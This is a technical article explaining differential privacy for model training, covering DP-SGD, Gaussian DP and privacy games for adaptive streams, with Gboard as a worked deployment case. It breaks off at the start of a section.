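# Differential privacy for training when inputs depend on earlier outputs

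## Differential privacy and noisy gradient training

Differential privacy is a mathematical condition on randomised algorithms that process data about people. An algorithm meets it when changing one person's data barely changes the probabilities of the algorithm's possible outputs, so anyone who sees an output can learn very little about that person in particular. The definition dates from a 2006 conference paper, whose journal version is Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017), *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*. Google, Apple, Microsoft and the US Census Bureau have since adopted it. Near, Darais and colleagues (2025), *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives advice on judging claims of differential privacy. In machine learning, it is usually used to train a model on private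 records while limiting what the model can reveal about any one of them.

A simple attack shows why randomness is necessary. In *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, Dwork and Roth (2014) imagine a medical database that gives exact counts of how many people in it have the sickle cell trait and how many people not named X have it. Each count covers a large group, but subtracting one from the other reveals X's status. Adding random noise to the answers obscures the difference while still letting an analyst learn general facts. For example, a study finding that smoking causes cancer may lead to a higher insurance premium for a smoker who took part. Differential privacy does not count this as a breach of his privacy, because his premium would have risen just the same if he had stayed out of the study.

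### The definition

A mechanism M is a randomised algorithm that takes a dataset D and releases an output M(D). Two datasets D and D′ are neighbouring if one turns into the other when a single record is replaced by a different one. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy, or (ε, δ)-DP, if for all neighbouring D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Under (ε, δ)-differential privacy, replacing one person's record can raise the probability of any set of outputs to at most e^ε times its original value, plus δ. The datasets are fixed, and the probabilities come only from the mechanism's random choices. The factor e^ε is about 1.105 when ε = 0.1 and 2 when ε = ln 2.

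Pure DP is the case δ = 0, in which the multiplicative bound holds for every output, however rare. Approximate DP allows δ above 0, but δ must be very small. A mechanism that publishes each record in full with probability δ, and otherwise releases nothing, satisfies (0, δ)-DP because replacing one record affects the output only when that record is published. Yet on a million records with δ = 0.001, it exposes about a thousand people. Practitioners therefore usually set δ below one over the number of records.

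"One record" should mean one person's data. If someone contributes many emails to a training set, protecting each email separately may not protect that person well, so the record should include all of their emails.

### Sensitivity and the Gaussian mechanism

How much noise a mechanism needs depends on how far one record can move the quantity it releases. The sensitivity of a vector-valued function f is

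sens(f) = max ‖f(D) − f(D′)‖,

where the maximum runs over all neighbouring datasets and ‖·‖ is the Euclidean norm, the ordinary length of a vector. This is the largest change that one person's data can cause. A count of people with some trait has sensitivity 1, because replacing one person moves the count by at most one.

The Gaussian mechanism releases f(D) + z, where each coordinate of z is an independent normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation σ · sens(f). The noise multiplier σ is the ratio of the noise's standard deviation to sens(f), the largest change the noise has to hide.

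Gaussian noise never gives pure DP. The ratio between two shifted normal densities grows without limit in the tails, so for any ε some extremely unlikely outputs break the multiplicative bound. Laplace noise, whose tails fall off more slowly, does give pure DP if its scale matches the L1 sensitivity, which sums the absolute changes in all coordinates. Private training mostly uses Gaussian noise, whose privacy guarantee is awkward to describe with an (ε, δ) pair.

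### Gaussian differential privacy

Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, proposed a description that fits better. Picture an adversary who sees one output and must decide whether it came from D or from D′. The adversary can err in two ways, by a false alarm or by a miss, and can lower one error rate only by accepting more of the other. A mechanism satisfies μ-Gaussian DP, or μ-GDP, if for every pair of neighbouring datasets and every test with false alarm rate α,

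miss rate ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The right-hand side is the best miss rate anyone can achieve when telling a normal variable with mean 0 from one with mean μ, both of variance 1, on the basis of a single draw. So μ-GDP means that detecting the change in one person's data is at least as hard as that textbook problem. At μ = 0 the adversary can only guess, and larger values mean weaker privacy.

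For the Gaussian mechanism the value of μ is simply 1/σ. Pillutla, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning*, give a short proof. Take a single-number function f and the worst case, f(D′) = f(D) + sens(f). Define

g(s) = f(D) + σ · sens(f) · s.

Applying g to a standard normal variable gives exactly the distribution of M(D). Shifting the variable's mean to 1/σ adds sens(f) to the result, which gives exactly the distribution of M(D′). Anyone who can tell the two outputs apart can tell the two normal variables apart equally well by applying g first. The same argument works for vectors, because the Gaussian noise has the same distribution in every direction and only the component along f(D′) − f(D) helps distinguish the outputs.

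Setting σ = 5 gives μ = 0.2. An adversary who tolerates a 5% false alarm rate then detects the change at most 7.4% of the time, compared with 5% for blind guessing. With μ = 1, the same adversary could detect it 26% of the time. Dong and colleagues regard μ up to 0.5 as reasonably private, 1 as borderline and 3 as basically non-private, since at 3 the false alarm and miss rates can both be as low as 7%. Pillutla and colleagues are slightly more lenient and describe μ = 1 as reasonably good, so the error rates are a safer guide than either set of labels.

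A μ-GDP guarantee converts exactly into (ε, δ) pairs. For every ε ≥ 0 the mechanism is (ε, δ)-DP with

δ = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2).

At μ = 0.2, choosing ε = 1 gives δ ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻⁸, and choosing ε = 0.5 gives δ ≈ 5.1 × 10⁻⁴. Both pairs describe the same mechanism, but each is only a partial description, and reporting just one can greatly overstate the privacy risk. In *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025) examined a private training run for which a full analysis caps an attacker's detection rate at 61% when the false alarm rate is 10%. Knowing only the run's ε at δ = 10⁻⁵, one could cap the detection rate only at 99.95%. A single μ matched the full analysis almost perfectly. Plain ε is a slightly better summary than μ for Laplace noise, but μ is a good summary for training with Gaussian noise.

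### Post-processing

Processing a private output does not weaken its privacy guarantee. If M is μ-GDP and g is any function, randomised or not, then g(M(D)) is also μ-GDP, and the same holds for (ε, δ)-DP. Later computation therefore cannot extract more about a person than the output already contained. Once g's random choices are fixed, g(M(D)) lands in a given set exactly when M(D) lands in a corresponding set, and the original guarantee already covers every set.

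For g to count as post-processing, it must not use the private data again. Rounding a noisy count is post-processing unless the result is then corrected against the original records.

### From gradient descent to DP-SGD

A model in machine learning is a long vector θ of numbers, its parameters. For each training record x a loss ℓ(θ; x) measures how badly the model does on that record. The gradient ∇ℓ(θ; x) is the direction in parameter space in which the loss rises fastest, so a small step the opposite way lowers it. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) starts from some θ₀ and takes one such step after another, each on a fresh record:

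θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η · ∇ℓ(θₜ₋₁; xₜ), for t = 1, 2, …, n.

The learning rate η sets the length of the steps.

Nothing in this procedure protects the records. An obvious remedy would be to train as usual and add noise to the finished model. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, explain why this works badly: in general nobody has a tight bound on how much the final parameters depend on one record, and noise large enough for the worst case would ruin the model. Their algorithm, DP-SGD, which builds on earlier private versions of gradient descent, controls the influence of each record during training instead. With one record per step, step t has four lines:

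1. **Compute the gradient.** vₜ = ∇ℓ(θₜ₋₁; xₜ).
2. **Clip it to norm 1.** gₜ = vₜ · min{1, 1/‖vₜ‖}.
3. **Add Gaussian noise.** ĝₜ = gₜ + zₜ, where each coordinate of zₜ is an independent normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 2σ.
4. **Update the model.** θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η · ĝₜ.

The first line is ordinary SGD. The second clips the gradient, because a raw gradient can have any length, so its sensitivity is unbounded and no finite amount of noise would be enough. Clipping leaves a gradient of norm 1 or less unchanged and scales a longer one down to norm 1 without changing its direction. For example, the gradient (3, 4) has norm 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8). Many engineers clip gradients for reasons unrelated to privacy, and they can usually clip the average over a group of records. Privacy requires clipping each record's gradient separately to limit the influence of any one record.

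The noise level in the third line follows from the clipping. If another record replaces xₜ while the current model stays the same, the clipped gradient could change from (0.6, 0.8) to (−0.6, −0.8). The distance between these is 2, the maximum for two vectors of norm at most 1, so one step has sensitivity 2. Noise of standard deviation 2σ therefore makes the step a Gaussian mechanism with multiplier σ, which is 1/σ-GDP. For μ = 0.2, σ is 5 and the noise has standard deviation 10 in every coordinate, while the entire clipped gradient has norm at most 1.

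With this much noise, learning from one record at a time is nearly hopeless. Real training runs add up the clipped gradients of a batch before adding noise. Replacing one record still changes the sum by at most 2, so the sum needs the same amount of noise as a single gradient, and dividing by the batch size then shrinks that noise. With a batch of 1,000 records, the noise on the average gradient falls from 10 to 0.01 per coordinate. The privacy argument for one step is otherwise unchanged, and the one-record version keeps the formulas short.

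The fourth line needs no privacy analysis of its own because it uses only the previous model and the noisy gradient. Once those are public, it is post-processing.

The factor of 2 comes from letting one record replace another. Abadi and colleagues compare a dataset with the same dataset minus one record, and some later work replaces the record with a blank whose gradient is always zero. Under either convention, the sum of clipped gradients changes by at most 1, so half the noise gives the same μ. Published figures that look twice as good may reflect only this difference in convention. From here on, neighbouring datasets differ by the replacement of one record, the clip norm is 1, steps run from 1 to n, and noise of standard deviation 2σ gives 1/σ-GDP for one step. A different clip norm would rescale the gradients and the noise together and leave μ unchanged.

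### Training as the release of running sums

With a fixed learning rate, the updates unroll. The first step gives θ₁ = θ₀ − ηĝ₁, the second gives θ₂ = θ₀ − η(ĝ₁ + ĝ₂), and after t steps

θₜ = θ₀ − η · (ĝ₁ + ĝ₂ + … + ĝₜ).

The model after t steps is the starting point minus the learning rate times the sum of the noisy gradients so far. If η = 0.1 and the first three noisy gradients of a one-parameter model are 2, −1 and 0.5, the running sums are 2, 1 and 1.5, and the parameter sits 0.2, 0.1 and 0.15 below its starting value. Since θ₀ and η are not secret, publishing every model amounts to publishing every running sum. It also amounts to publishing every noisy gradient, because ĝₜ = (θₜ₋₁ − θₜ)/η. Post-processing works in both directions, so all three releases have the same privacy guarantee. (A learning rate that changes over time gives weighted sums instead.)

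The error in private training comes from noise that accumulates in the sums. With independent noise, each coordinate of the sum has noise of standard deviation 2σ√t after t steps, which is 100 when σ = 5 and t = 100. This accumulation is one reason to use correlated noise, which partly cancels from step to step.

Researchers studied how to release running sums privately before anyone connected the problem with training. Early work on differential privacy assumed a static dataset. *Differential Privacy Under Continual Observation* (Dwork, Naor and colleagues, 2010) considered data that keep arriving, such as visits to a website where people check whether their symptoms suggest H1N1 flu. Health officials want up-to-date totals, and each visitor wants to stay hidden. In this setting, called continual release, inputs arrive one at a time and the mechanism produces an output after each. The basic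 task is to count the ones in a stream of zeros and ones, releasing an estimate of the total so far after every item. Two streams are neighbouring if they have the same length and differ in one item, and the privacy guarantee must cover the whole sequence of outputs together. Private training fits this description, with clipped gradients in place of zeros and ones.

When the stream is fixed in advance, the privacy proof is short. We concatenate the gradients g₁, …, gₙ into one long vector. A neighbouring stream differs in only one gradient, so this vector changes by at most 2. Adding noise of standard deviation 2σ to every coordinate is a single application of the Gaussian mechanism, so the full sequence of noisy gradients is 1/σ-GDP, as are all the running sums. With σ = 5, the guarantee is μ = 0.2 for the whole stream, however long it is.

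The proof assumes that changing one record leaves the other gradients unchanged. In training, the other gradients may change too, because each gradient is computed at a model that depends on earlier noisy outputs. Does a guarantee proved for streams fixed in advance still hold when inputs depend on earlier outputs?

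## Why each gradient depends on earlier outputs

The mechanism can receive an adaptive stream even when the training set stays fixed throughout a run. Its inputs are gradients rather than records, and step t computes its gradient at the model θₜ₋₁, which depends on the mechanism's outputs 1 to t − 1. *Improved Differential Privacy for SGD via Optimal Private Linear Operators* (Denisov, McMahan and colleagues, 2022) therefore requires an adaptive privacy analysis even for training examples in a fixed order. *Separating Oblivious and Adaptive Differential Privacy under Continual Observation* (Bun, Gaboardi and Wagaman, 2026) makes the same point about static datasets, and *Back to Square Roots* (Kalinin, McKenna and colleagues, 2025) notes the same dependence in training with momentum and weight decay.

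### A two-step example

For example, a model might have a single parameter θ and the loss ℓ(θ; x) = ½(θ − x)². The gradient is θ − x, so each step moves θ towards the current record x. Training starts at θ = 0 with a learning rate of 0.5 and uses two records. The first is either 0.8 or −0.8, and the second is 0.2. An adversary wants to know the value of the first. Every gradient is smaller than 1 in absolute value, so clipping changes nothing.

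Without noise, the first gradient in one case is 0 − 0.8 = −0.8, which moves the model to 0 − 0.5 × (−0.8) = 0.4. The second gradient is then 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. In the other case, the first gradient is 0.8, the model moves to −0.4, and the second gradient is −0.4 − 0.2 = −0.6. The second record is the same in both cases, but its gradient differs in size and sign.

The proof for fixed streams does not apply here because it assumes that replacing one record changes only one gradient. The streams here are (−0.8, 0.2) and (0.8, −0.6), which differ in both places. The distance between them is √(1.6² + 0.8²) ≈ 1.79. This is below 2, the sensitivity the proof relies on, but if the first record changed from 1 to −1, the distance would be √(2² + 1²) ≈ 2.24. In a longer run, every gradient from the changed record onwards might move by as much as 2, so a stream of n gradients could move by 2√n. For 100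 steps that is 20, and a single application of the Gaussian mechanism would need ten times as much noise as it would for a sensitivity of 2.

Suppose noise is added and the first released gradient is −0.5. The update uses this noisy value, not the true gradient, so whichever record came first, the new model is 0 − 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25 and the second gradient is 0.25 − 0.2 = 0.05.

| | First record 0.8 | First record −0.8 |
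|---|---|---|
| First gradient | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| Second gradient without noise | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| Noise that leads to a release of −0.5 | 0.3 | −1.3 |
| Model after that release | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Second gradient after that release | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The adversary can still learn a little from the first release, because a noise value of 0.3 is slightly more likely than one of −1.3. With σ = 5, the noise has standard deviation 10 and the ratio of the two densities is about 1.008, so seeing −0.5 raises the odds of 0.8 against −0.8 by less than 1%. The second release is 0.05 plus fresh noise in both cases, so it doesn't change the odds.

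Once the released outputs are fixed, the changed record no longer affects later gradients through the model, because that effect came only through those outputs, which the adversary has already seen. Pillutla and colleagues base all the privacy analysis in their tutorial on a theorem of this kind. For Gaussian noise, it lets them analyse a procedure whose models are fixed beforehand, so a changed record alters only its own gradient. They warn that the same does not hold for every mechanism.

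Even in the example, one condition of the argument is that the data reach the model only through released outputs. If an engineer lowered the learning rate after looking at the raw gradients, the first record would affect the second gradient through the learning rate as well as through the released output. In *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) avoid this problem in a version of their training method that adjusts the clip norm during training. The adjustment depends on how many updates fall below the current norm, and they add noise to that count before using it.

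The argument also requires fresh noise at the second step. Suppose the mechanism instead subtracted half of the first step's noise from the second release. Before any fresh noise is added, that release would be 0.05 − 0.15 = −0.10 in one case and 0.05 + 0.65 = 0.70 in the other. The outputs now differ even though the gradients are still equal, so correlated noise needs a further argument.

### Three sources of dependence

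In the example, the dependence comes from the optimiser's own loop. It is purely mechanical, because a formula determines the gradient from the model and the record. It arises in every DP-SGD run, even one on decades-old medical records whose subjects will never hear of the model.

People can also react to a model once it is in use. A phone keyboard suggests the next word, the user accepts it, and the suggestion becomes part of what the user has typed. If that text later trains a model, the records have changed in response to earlier outputs. Suppose the second person in the example sees the model after step 1, and their record moves from 0.2 halfway towards it. Without noise, the second record becomes 0.3 or −0.1, depending on the first record. After a release of −0.5, the second record is 0.225 and the second gradient is 0.025 in both cases. The reaction does no extra harm to the first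 person's privacy because it responds to something already public.

Online learning has the same structure, because an algorithm must decide in each round before seeing the outcome, which may depend on its earlier decisions. Jain, Raskhodnikova and colleagues (2022), in *The Price of Differential Privacy under Continual Observation*, observe that research on private online learning had implicitly relied on adaptive privacy without formally defining it.

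One person's record can also affect another's without going through the model. If the second person is answering a text message from the first, the second record may change with the first even when every released output stays the same. A guarantee for one changed record does not cover this directly, but it implies a weaker guarantee for groups. Under pure DP, two records that change together have protection at 2ε instead of ε. Abadi and colleagues call this graceful degradation, which is a fair description for two friends, but the guarantee is weaker for a long group chat, where many records may change together.

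The hardest kind of dependence to protect against comes from a participant who studies the released models and chooses a contribution to expose someone else. Abadi and colleagues allow for an adversary who controls some or even all of the other training data, which they note nobody can always rule out when the data are crowdsourced. In the example, an attacker who sees the model 0.25 could submit 0.25 as the second record, which makes the second gradient zero, or submit something extreme. With fresh Gaussian noise neither choice helps, because the attacker would make the same choice in both cases after seeing the same output. But some mechanisms leak only on rare inputs that depend on earlier outputs, which an attacker can look for but an optimiser would reach only by accident.

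Jain and colleagues treat the process that generates the data and the attack on it as a single adversary, which can use past outputs in any way to choose its inputs. A guarantee against every such adversary covers an optimiser following its update rule, a user responding to the model, and a saboteur. A separate privacy definition for each source of dependence would be awkward, because one training run can involve all of them.

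### What a deployed guarantee covers

Google's Android keyboard, Gboard, is a well-documented case in which users react to privately trained models. Google trains the keyboard's language models by federated learning, in which a central server coordinates many devices to train a shared model. Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (2024) dates the keyboard's first formal differential privacy guarantees to 2022. In the system that Xu and colleagues describe, the server sends the current model to at least 6,500 phones in a typical round. Each phone computes an update from its own text, and the server combines the clipped updates with noise. The noise comes from DP-FTRL, a correlated noise method that *Practical and Private (Deep) Learning Without Sampling or Shuffling* (2021) proposed partly because federated systems have little control over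 which data arrive when.

Xu and colleagues measure the share of suggestions that users accept, which they call the "picked rate". The new German next-word model's picked rate was 8.28% higher than that of the model it replaced. They use this rate to judge the product, not to estimate how much suggestions affect later training data.

The published guarantee protects all of a device's data in a single training run, assuming Google runs the mechanism correctly. Only the final model goes into the keyboard, but the guarantee applies to the full sequence of noisy gradients and so to every intermediate model, including those sent to participating phones. This matters for adaptivity because a phone's owner could inspect an intermediate model before contributing again. A phone that breaks the rules may lose its own protection but does not weaken anyone else's. The guarantee does not cover hyperparameter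 tuning or the choice of the final model from live tests.

Google states these guarantees in zero-concentrated differential privacy, or zCDP, whose parameter ρ equals μ²/2 for the Gaussian mechanism. The next-word models in the 2023 paper have ρ from 0.25 to 1.86, which corresponds to μ from about 0.71 to 1.93 and, at δ = 10⁻¹⁰, to ε from 4.49 to 13.69. These figures apply when one phone's real updates are replaced with zeros. Replacing one phone's data with another's would double each μ. Judged by the error rates that μ describes, the protection at μ = 1.93 is not strong.

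The limit to a single run also matters because the main feedback from users passes from one run to the next. A launched model shapes what people type, and their typing trains its successor. zCDP guarantees add up even when the second mechanism depends on the first one's output, so a phone that takes part in two runs has a total ρ equal to the sum of the ρ values for each run. The figure for one run doesn't include the other, so someone has to add them.

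A newer system removes some of the dependence within a run. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes Gboard training in which phones upload encrypted training data instead of gradients. Training takes place inside trusted execution environments, isolated parts of a server where outsiders can verify what code is running. All the uploads arrive before training starts, so neither users nor an attacker who controls some of the phones can react to that run's intermediate models. For a Japanese model, Google collected 17.8 million uploads over about six days, and data that arrived later could not enter the run. Each gradient still depends on earlier outputs, because the program computes it at a model built from earlier noisy gradients. The uploaded text may also reflect suggestions from the model the keyboard was using at the time.

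In a live test with 3.5 million devices in each arm, the best English model from the new system had ρ = 0.215 (μ ≈ 0.66), against 0.641 (μ ≈ 1.13) for the production model. Typing speed and the rate at which users corrected words were essentially unchanged. Daly and colleagues attribute the improvement to better scheduling rather than to cutting off users' reactions. Because all the data was available, they could spread out each phone's contributions. In their comparison at 5,000 rounds, a phone took part in at most three rounds instead of eight. A phone whose data went into both the production model and the new one would have a total ρ of 0.856, or μ ≈ 1.31.

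The new system also lets outsiders check part of the guarantee. Each upload includes an access policy containing the one program allowed to process it, and a public log records that policy. The paper's sample policy includes a program that stops with an error if the ρ it computes exceeds 0.58. This improves on having to trust the server, although Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current trusted hardware has known security limitations.

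### Whether training can avoid the loop

Not all private learning requires the loop. Several methods add noise once and make a single release, so none of their computations on private data depends on an earlier release. They work well for simple models, but each needs something that deep networks lack.

**Output perturbation** trains without noise and then adds noise to the final parameters. The training loop still runs, but its result is a function of the dataset, so only that function's sensitivity matters. *Output Perturbation for Differentially Private Convex Optimization* (2021) defines this sensitivity as the largest distance between the loss minimisers of two neighbouring datasets. This definition requires a unique minimiser, which strong convexity guarantees. A loss is strongly convex with constant λ if its curvature is at least λ in every direction.

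Let F be the average loss over N records and F′ the average after one record is replaced, with minimisers w and w′. Suppose each record's gradient has norm at most L.

1. At w′ the gradient of F′ is zero, because w′ minimises F′.
2. F and F′ differ in one record out of N, so the gradient of F at w′ has length at most 2L/N.
3. Strong convexity makes the gradient of F at w′ at least λ‖w′ − w‖ long.
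4. Therefore ‖w′ − w‖ ≤ 2L/(λN).

The minimiser of the loss in the two-step example is the average of the records. If 1,000 people each contribute a number between −1 and 1, replacing one person's number moves the average by at most 0.002. Adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.01 to the average then gives μ = 0.2, and training requires only this one noisy number.

**Objective perturbation** adds the noise before minimising. *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* (2009) draws one random vector b, adds the term b·θ/N to the average loss and releases the minimiser of the sum. In the averaging example, this gives the average minus b/N, which is output perturbation, but for other losses the two methods differ. At the exact minimum the gradient of the perturbed loss is zero, so the released model and the data determine b. One can then calculate how likely the model was from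 how likely b was. This calculation depends on the curvature of the loss, so the proof also needs bounds on it.

If the solver stops early, the gradient is not quite zero and this argument no longer applies. *Privacy Loss of Noise Perturbation via Concentration Analysis of A Product Measure* (2025) calls finding the exact minimum impractical for large problems and uses a later variant, approximate minima perturbation, which keeps the guarantee when the solver only gets close to the minimum.

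**Regression from noisy summary statistics** removes the need to return to the data. In linear regression each record has a feature vector a and a target y, and the model predicts y by a·θ. The least-squares solution satisfies

(Σ aᵢaᵢᵀ) θ = Σ aᵢyᵢ,

so the data matter only through the two sums. If ‖a‖ and |y| are at most 1, one record's contribution to the two sums together has norm at most √2, and replacing it moves them by at most 2√2. A single application of the Gaussian mechanism can therefore release both. Solving the equation afterwards is post-processing, and so is running gradient descent for a million steps, because the noisy sums are enough to estimate the gradient at any θ. The method needs bounded data and a loss that a fixed set of sums can describe. It also gets expensive as the number of features grows, since 1,000 features already require about 500,000 noisy statistics.

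Deep networks fail these requirements. No short list of sums over the records is enough to compute their gradient at every possible model, so the optimiser must use the records again for each new model. Their losses are also not convex, and two neighbouring datasets may have minimisers that are far apart. Adding a penalty on large parameters makes a convex loss strongly convex, but for a deep network the penalty would have to outweigh the strongest negative curvature anywhere in the loss. A penalty that large could easily outweigh the influence of the data on the trained model.

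One could try to bound how far apart two noiseless training runs can end up, instead of using minimisers. This would work in the two-step example, where the loss is strongly convex, so each later step on a shared record halves the gap between the models, from 0.8 to 0.4 to 0.2. Without convexity, the gap can grow. If the gradient can change by up to β for each unit the model moves, one step at learning rate η can multiply the gap by 1 + ηβ. With ηβ = 0.1, a thousand steps can multiply it by about 10⁴¹.

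Clipping limits each run to moving at most η per step, so after n steps the final models from two neighbouring datasets are at most 2ηn apart. Noise scaled to this bound would have standard deviation 2σηn in every coordinate, while the noise that DP-SGD accumulates with the same σ has a standard deviation of only 2ση√n when each record is used once. Over 10,000 steps, the noise scaled to the bound is 100 times as large. With batches of 1,000, it is 100,000 times as large, because averaging reduces DP-SGD's noise but not the worst-case distance between the models. Real runs on neighbouring datasets probably finish much closer together, but a privacy guarantee requires a proven bound.

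Noisy gradient training has much weaker requirements. *Gradient Perturbation is Underrated for Differentially Private Convex Optimization* (2019) points out that the sensitivity of this method depends only on the size of the gradients, which clipping controls for any model. Bounding the gradients is enough because each update starts from a model determined by the released outputs. With those outputs fixed, runs on two neighbouring datasets start each update from the same model, so differences between them do not accumulate. Keeping the intermediate models secret changes what an adversary sees, but the gradients still depend on earlier noisy outputs.

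## The game that defines privacy for adaptive streams

Differential privacy compares a mechanism's behaviour on two inputs that differ in one person's data. In an adaptive stream, later items depend on the mechanism's earlier outputs, so nobody can write down the two inputs in advance. The definition now in use extends an older one for fixed streams by comparing two runs of a game in which an adversary supplies the stream one item at a time.

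### The definition for fixed streams

Let G = (g₁, …, gₙ) be a stream, and let M(G) = (a₁, …, aₙ) be the outputs of a mechanism that must release aₜ before it receives gₜ₊₁. In training, the items are clipped gradients and the outputs are noisy gradients or running sums. The mechanism is (ε, δ)-DP for fixed streams if, for all neighbouring streams G and H and every set S of output sequences,

Pr[M(G) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(H) ∈ S] + δ.

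This is the ordinary definition of differential privacy, with the stream as the dataset and the whole output sequence as a single output. Protecting each output separately would not be enough. Suppose the first output is g₁ plus some noise and the second is the same noise alone. Neither reveals much about g₁, but subtracting the second from the first gives g₁ exactly.

Dwork and colleagues introduced this definition, for pure DP, in their 2010 paper on continual observation. Their streams can include a symbol for "nothing happened", so a person who never visits a website doesn't make the stream shorter. They distinguish two kinds of neighbouring streams. Event-level neighbours differ in one item, which is enough for a flu website that each person visits once. User-level neighbours may differ in every item that one person contributed, which suits a search engine better. *Private and continual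 release of statistics* (Chan, Shi and Song, 2011) studies the same setting for websites that keep publishing updated statistics, such as lists of popular items.

In this definition, G and H are both complete before the mechanism draws any noise. A training run has no such pair of streams.

### A game with one challenge

Jain and colleagues keep the adversary's strategy the same in both runs and change only one item it supplies. The adversary is any procedure, possibly a random one, that chooses the next item based on what has happened so far. It need not be hostile. For example, a city that adjusts its social distancing rules after seeing noisy COVID counts is part of such a procedure, because its rules affect later counts.

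The game has a hidden side, L or R, which stays the same throughout. Neither the adversary nor the mechanism knows it. Each round t from 1 to n goes as follows:

1. The adversary declares the round ordinary or a challenge. It can issue only one challenge in the whole game.
2. In an ordinary round, it sends one item, and the mechanism receives that item.
3. In the challenge round, it sends a pair of items, one for L and one for R. The mechanism receives only the item for the hidden side, with no sign that this round is special.
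4. The mechanism releases aₜ, and the adversary sees it before choosing its next message.

The adversary's view consists of its own random choices and every message it has sent or received. Write V_L for its view at the end of a game with side L, and V_R for its view with side R. The mechanism is (ε, δ)-DP for adaptive streams if, for every adversary and every set S of views,

Pr[V_L ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[V_R ∈ S] + δ,

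and the same holds with L and R exchanged. Denisov and colleagues point out that other measures of privacy can replace this inequality. Under μ-GDP, for instance, telling V_L from V_R must be at least as hard as telling a standard normal variable from one shifted by μ.

The adversary doesn't have to announce a guess, because any guess would be a function of its view and the privacy guarantee already covers it by post-processing. For example, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, an adversary that guesses "L" in half of the games with side R can guess "L" in at most about 55% of the games with side L.

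A privacy proof needs to consider only deterministic adversaries. Fixing the outcome of an adversary's random choices makes it deterministic, and if the inequality holds for every possible outcome, it also holds on average. When the adversary is deterministic, the outputs determine everything else in the view, so the proof only has to compare the distributions of a₁, …, aₙ under the two sides.

The older definition, which covers fixed streams, is a special case. Jain and colleagues observe that an adversary that chooses all its items in advance (n − 1 ordinary ones and two for the challenge) is presenting two neighbouring fixed streams. Privacy for adaptive streams therefore implies privacy for fixed streams, but some mechanisms that are private for fixed streams are not private for adaptive ones.

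### Three rounds with numbers

For example, a mechanism could receive numbers between −1 and 1 and add fresh normal noise with standard deviation 2 to each. This is the noise level for σ = 1, or μ = 1.

The adversary sends 0.5 in round 1, and the first output determines when it issues the challenge. If that output is positive, the adversary issues the challenge in round 2, with 1 for side L and −1 for side R. In round 3 it sends 1 if the second output was positive and −1 otherwise. If the first output is not positive, the adversary sends 0 in round 2 and issues the challenge in round 3.

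Suppose the noise values are 1.2, 0.4 and −0.7. The table shows what happens on each side with the same noise.

| Round | Noise | Item received, side L | Output, side L | Item received, side R | Output, side R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 1 | 1.4 | −1 | −0.6 |
| 3 | −0.7 | 1 | 0.3 | −1 | −1.7 |

The mechanism receives the stream (0.5, 1, 1) on side L and (0.5, −1, −1) on side R. The streams differ in two places, although the adversary issued only one challenge. In a longer game, they could differ in every round after the challenge. Jain and colleagues call this the main difficulty in analysing privacy, because earlier proofs compared streams that differ in a single item.

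The adversary sees only one of the two output columns. Suppose the side is L, so it sees 1.7, 1.4 and 0.3. To measure how strongly this points to L, we ask what noise would have produced the same outputs on side R. In the second round, it would have been 2.4 instead of 0.4. In the third round, the adversary would still have sent 1, because it would still have seen 1.4, so the noise would again have been −0.7. Only the second noise value differs, and the ratio of the two probability densities is

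exp((2.4² − 0.4²) / (2 · 2²)) = e^0.7 ≈ 2.0.

The adversary's view is about twice as likely under L as under R. If it initially thought both sides equally likely, it should now assign L a probability of 67%. The third round did not help it tell the sides apart, even though with the same noise it would have sent a different item in that round on side R.

The best way to guess the side in this game is to choose L if the output of the challenge round is positive. This guess is right 69% of the time, the highest success rate that μ = 1 allows when both sides are equally likely. With σ = 5, the success rate drops to 54%.

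### A version for people who contribute several times

A single challenge is enough when one person's data is used in only one step. Most training runs use each record several times, so replacing a record changes the mechanism's input in several steps.

Denisov and colleagues describe a version of the game that allows for this. In every round, the adversary sends two items, gₜ and hₜ, which extend two sequences, G and H. The hidden side determines whether the mechanism receives the items of G or H. The two items may be equal, and usually are. After each round, it must still be possible to complete the two sequences so that they become neighbouring streams. Checking this only at the end of the game would be too late, because the mechanism would already have released outputs based on items that broke this rule.

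The designer of the mechanism decides which streams count as neighbouring. If neighbours differ in one item, the game is the same as before, and the challenge is the round in which gₜ and hₜ differ. Suppose instead that a run has four steps and uses each person's data either in steps 1 and 3 or in steps 2 and 4. Neighbouring streams may then differ in only one of these pairs of steps. An adversary that sends two different items in round 1 may do so again in round 3, but must send equal items in rounds 2 and 4.

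The game with one challenge covers several contributions only indirectly, by changing them one at a time and adding up the effects. For three contributions and ε = 1, the guarantee weakens to ε = 3 and a δ about 11 times as large. Analysing the contributions together can give a stronger guarantee. With fresh Gaussian noise, for example, three contributions multiply μ by √3 ≈ 1.73 instead of 3.

The definition of neighbouring streams can also limit how far apart two items may be. When training uses batches, for example, it can require gₜ and hₜ to be within a distance of 2, the most that replacing one record can move a sum of clipped gradients. It could also let neighbouring streams differ in the items of two friends, to cover text messages that change together.

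### Why the game covers training

The game's guarantee extends to training because we can treat the rest of the training procedure as an adversary, even though the game's definition includes no models, losses or training sets.

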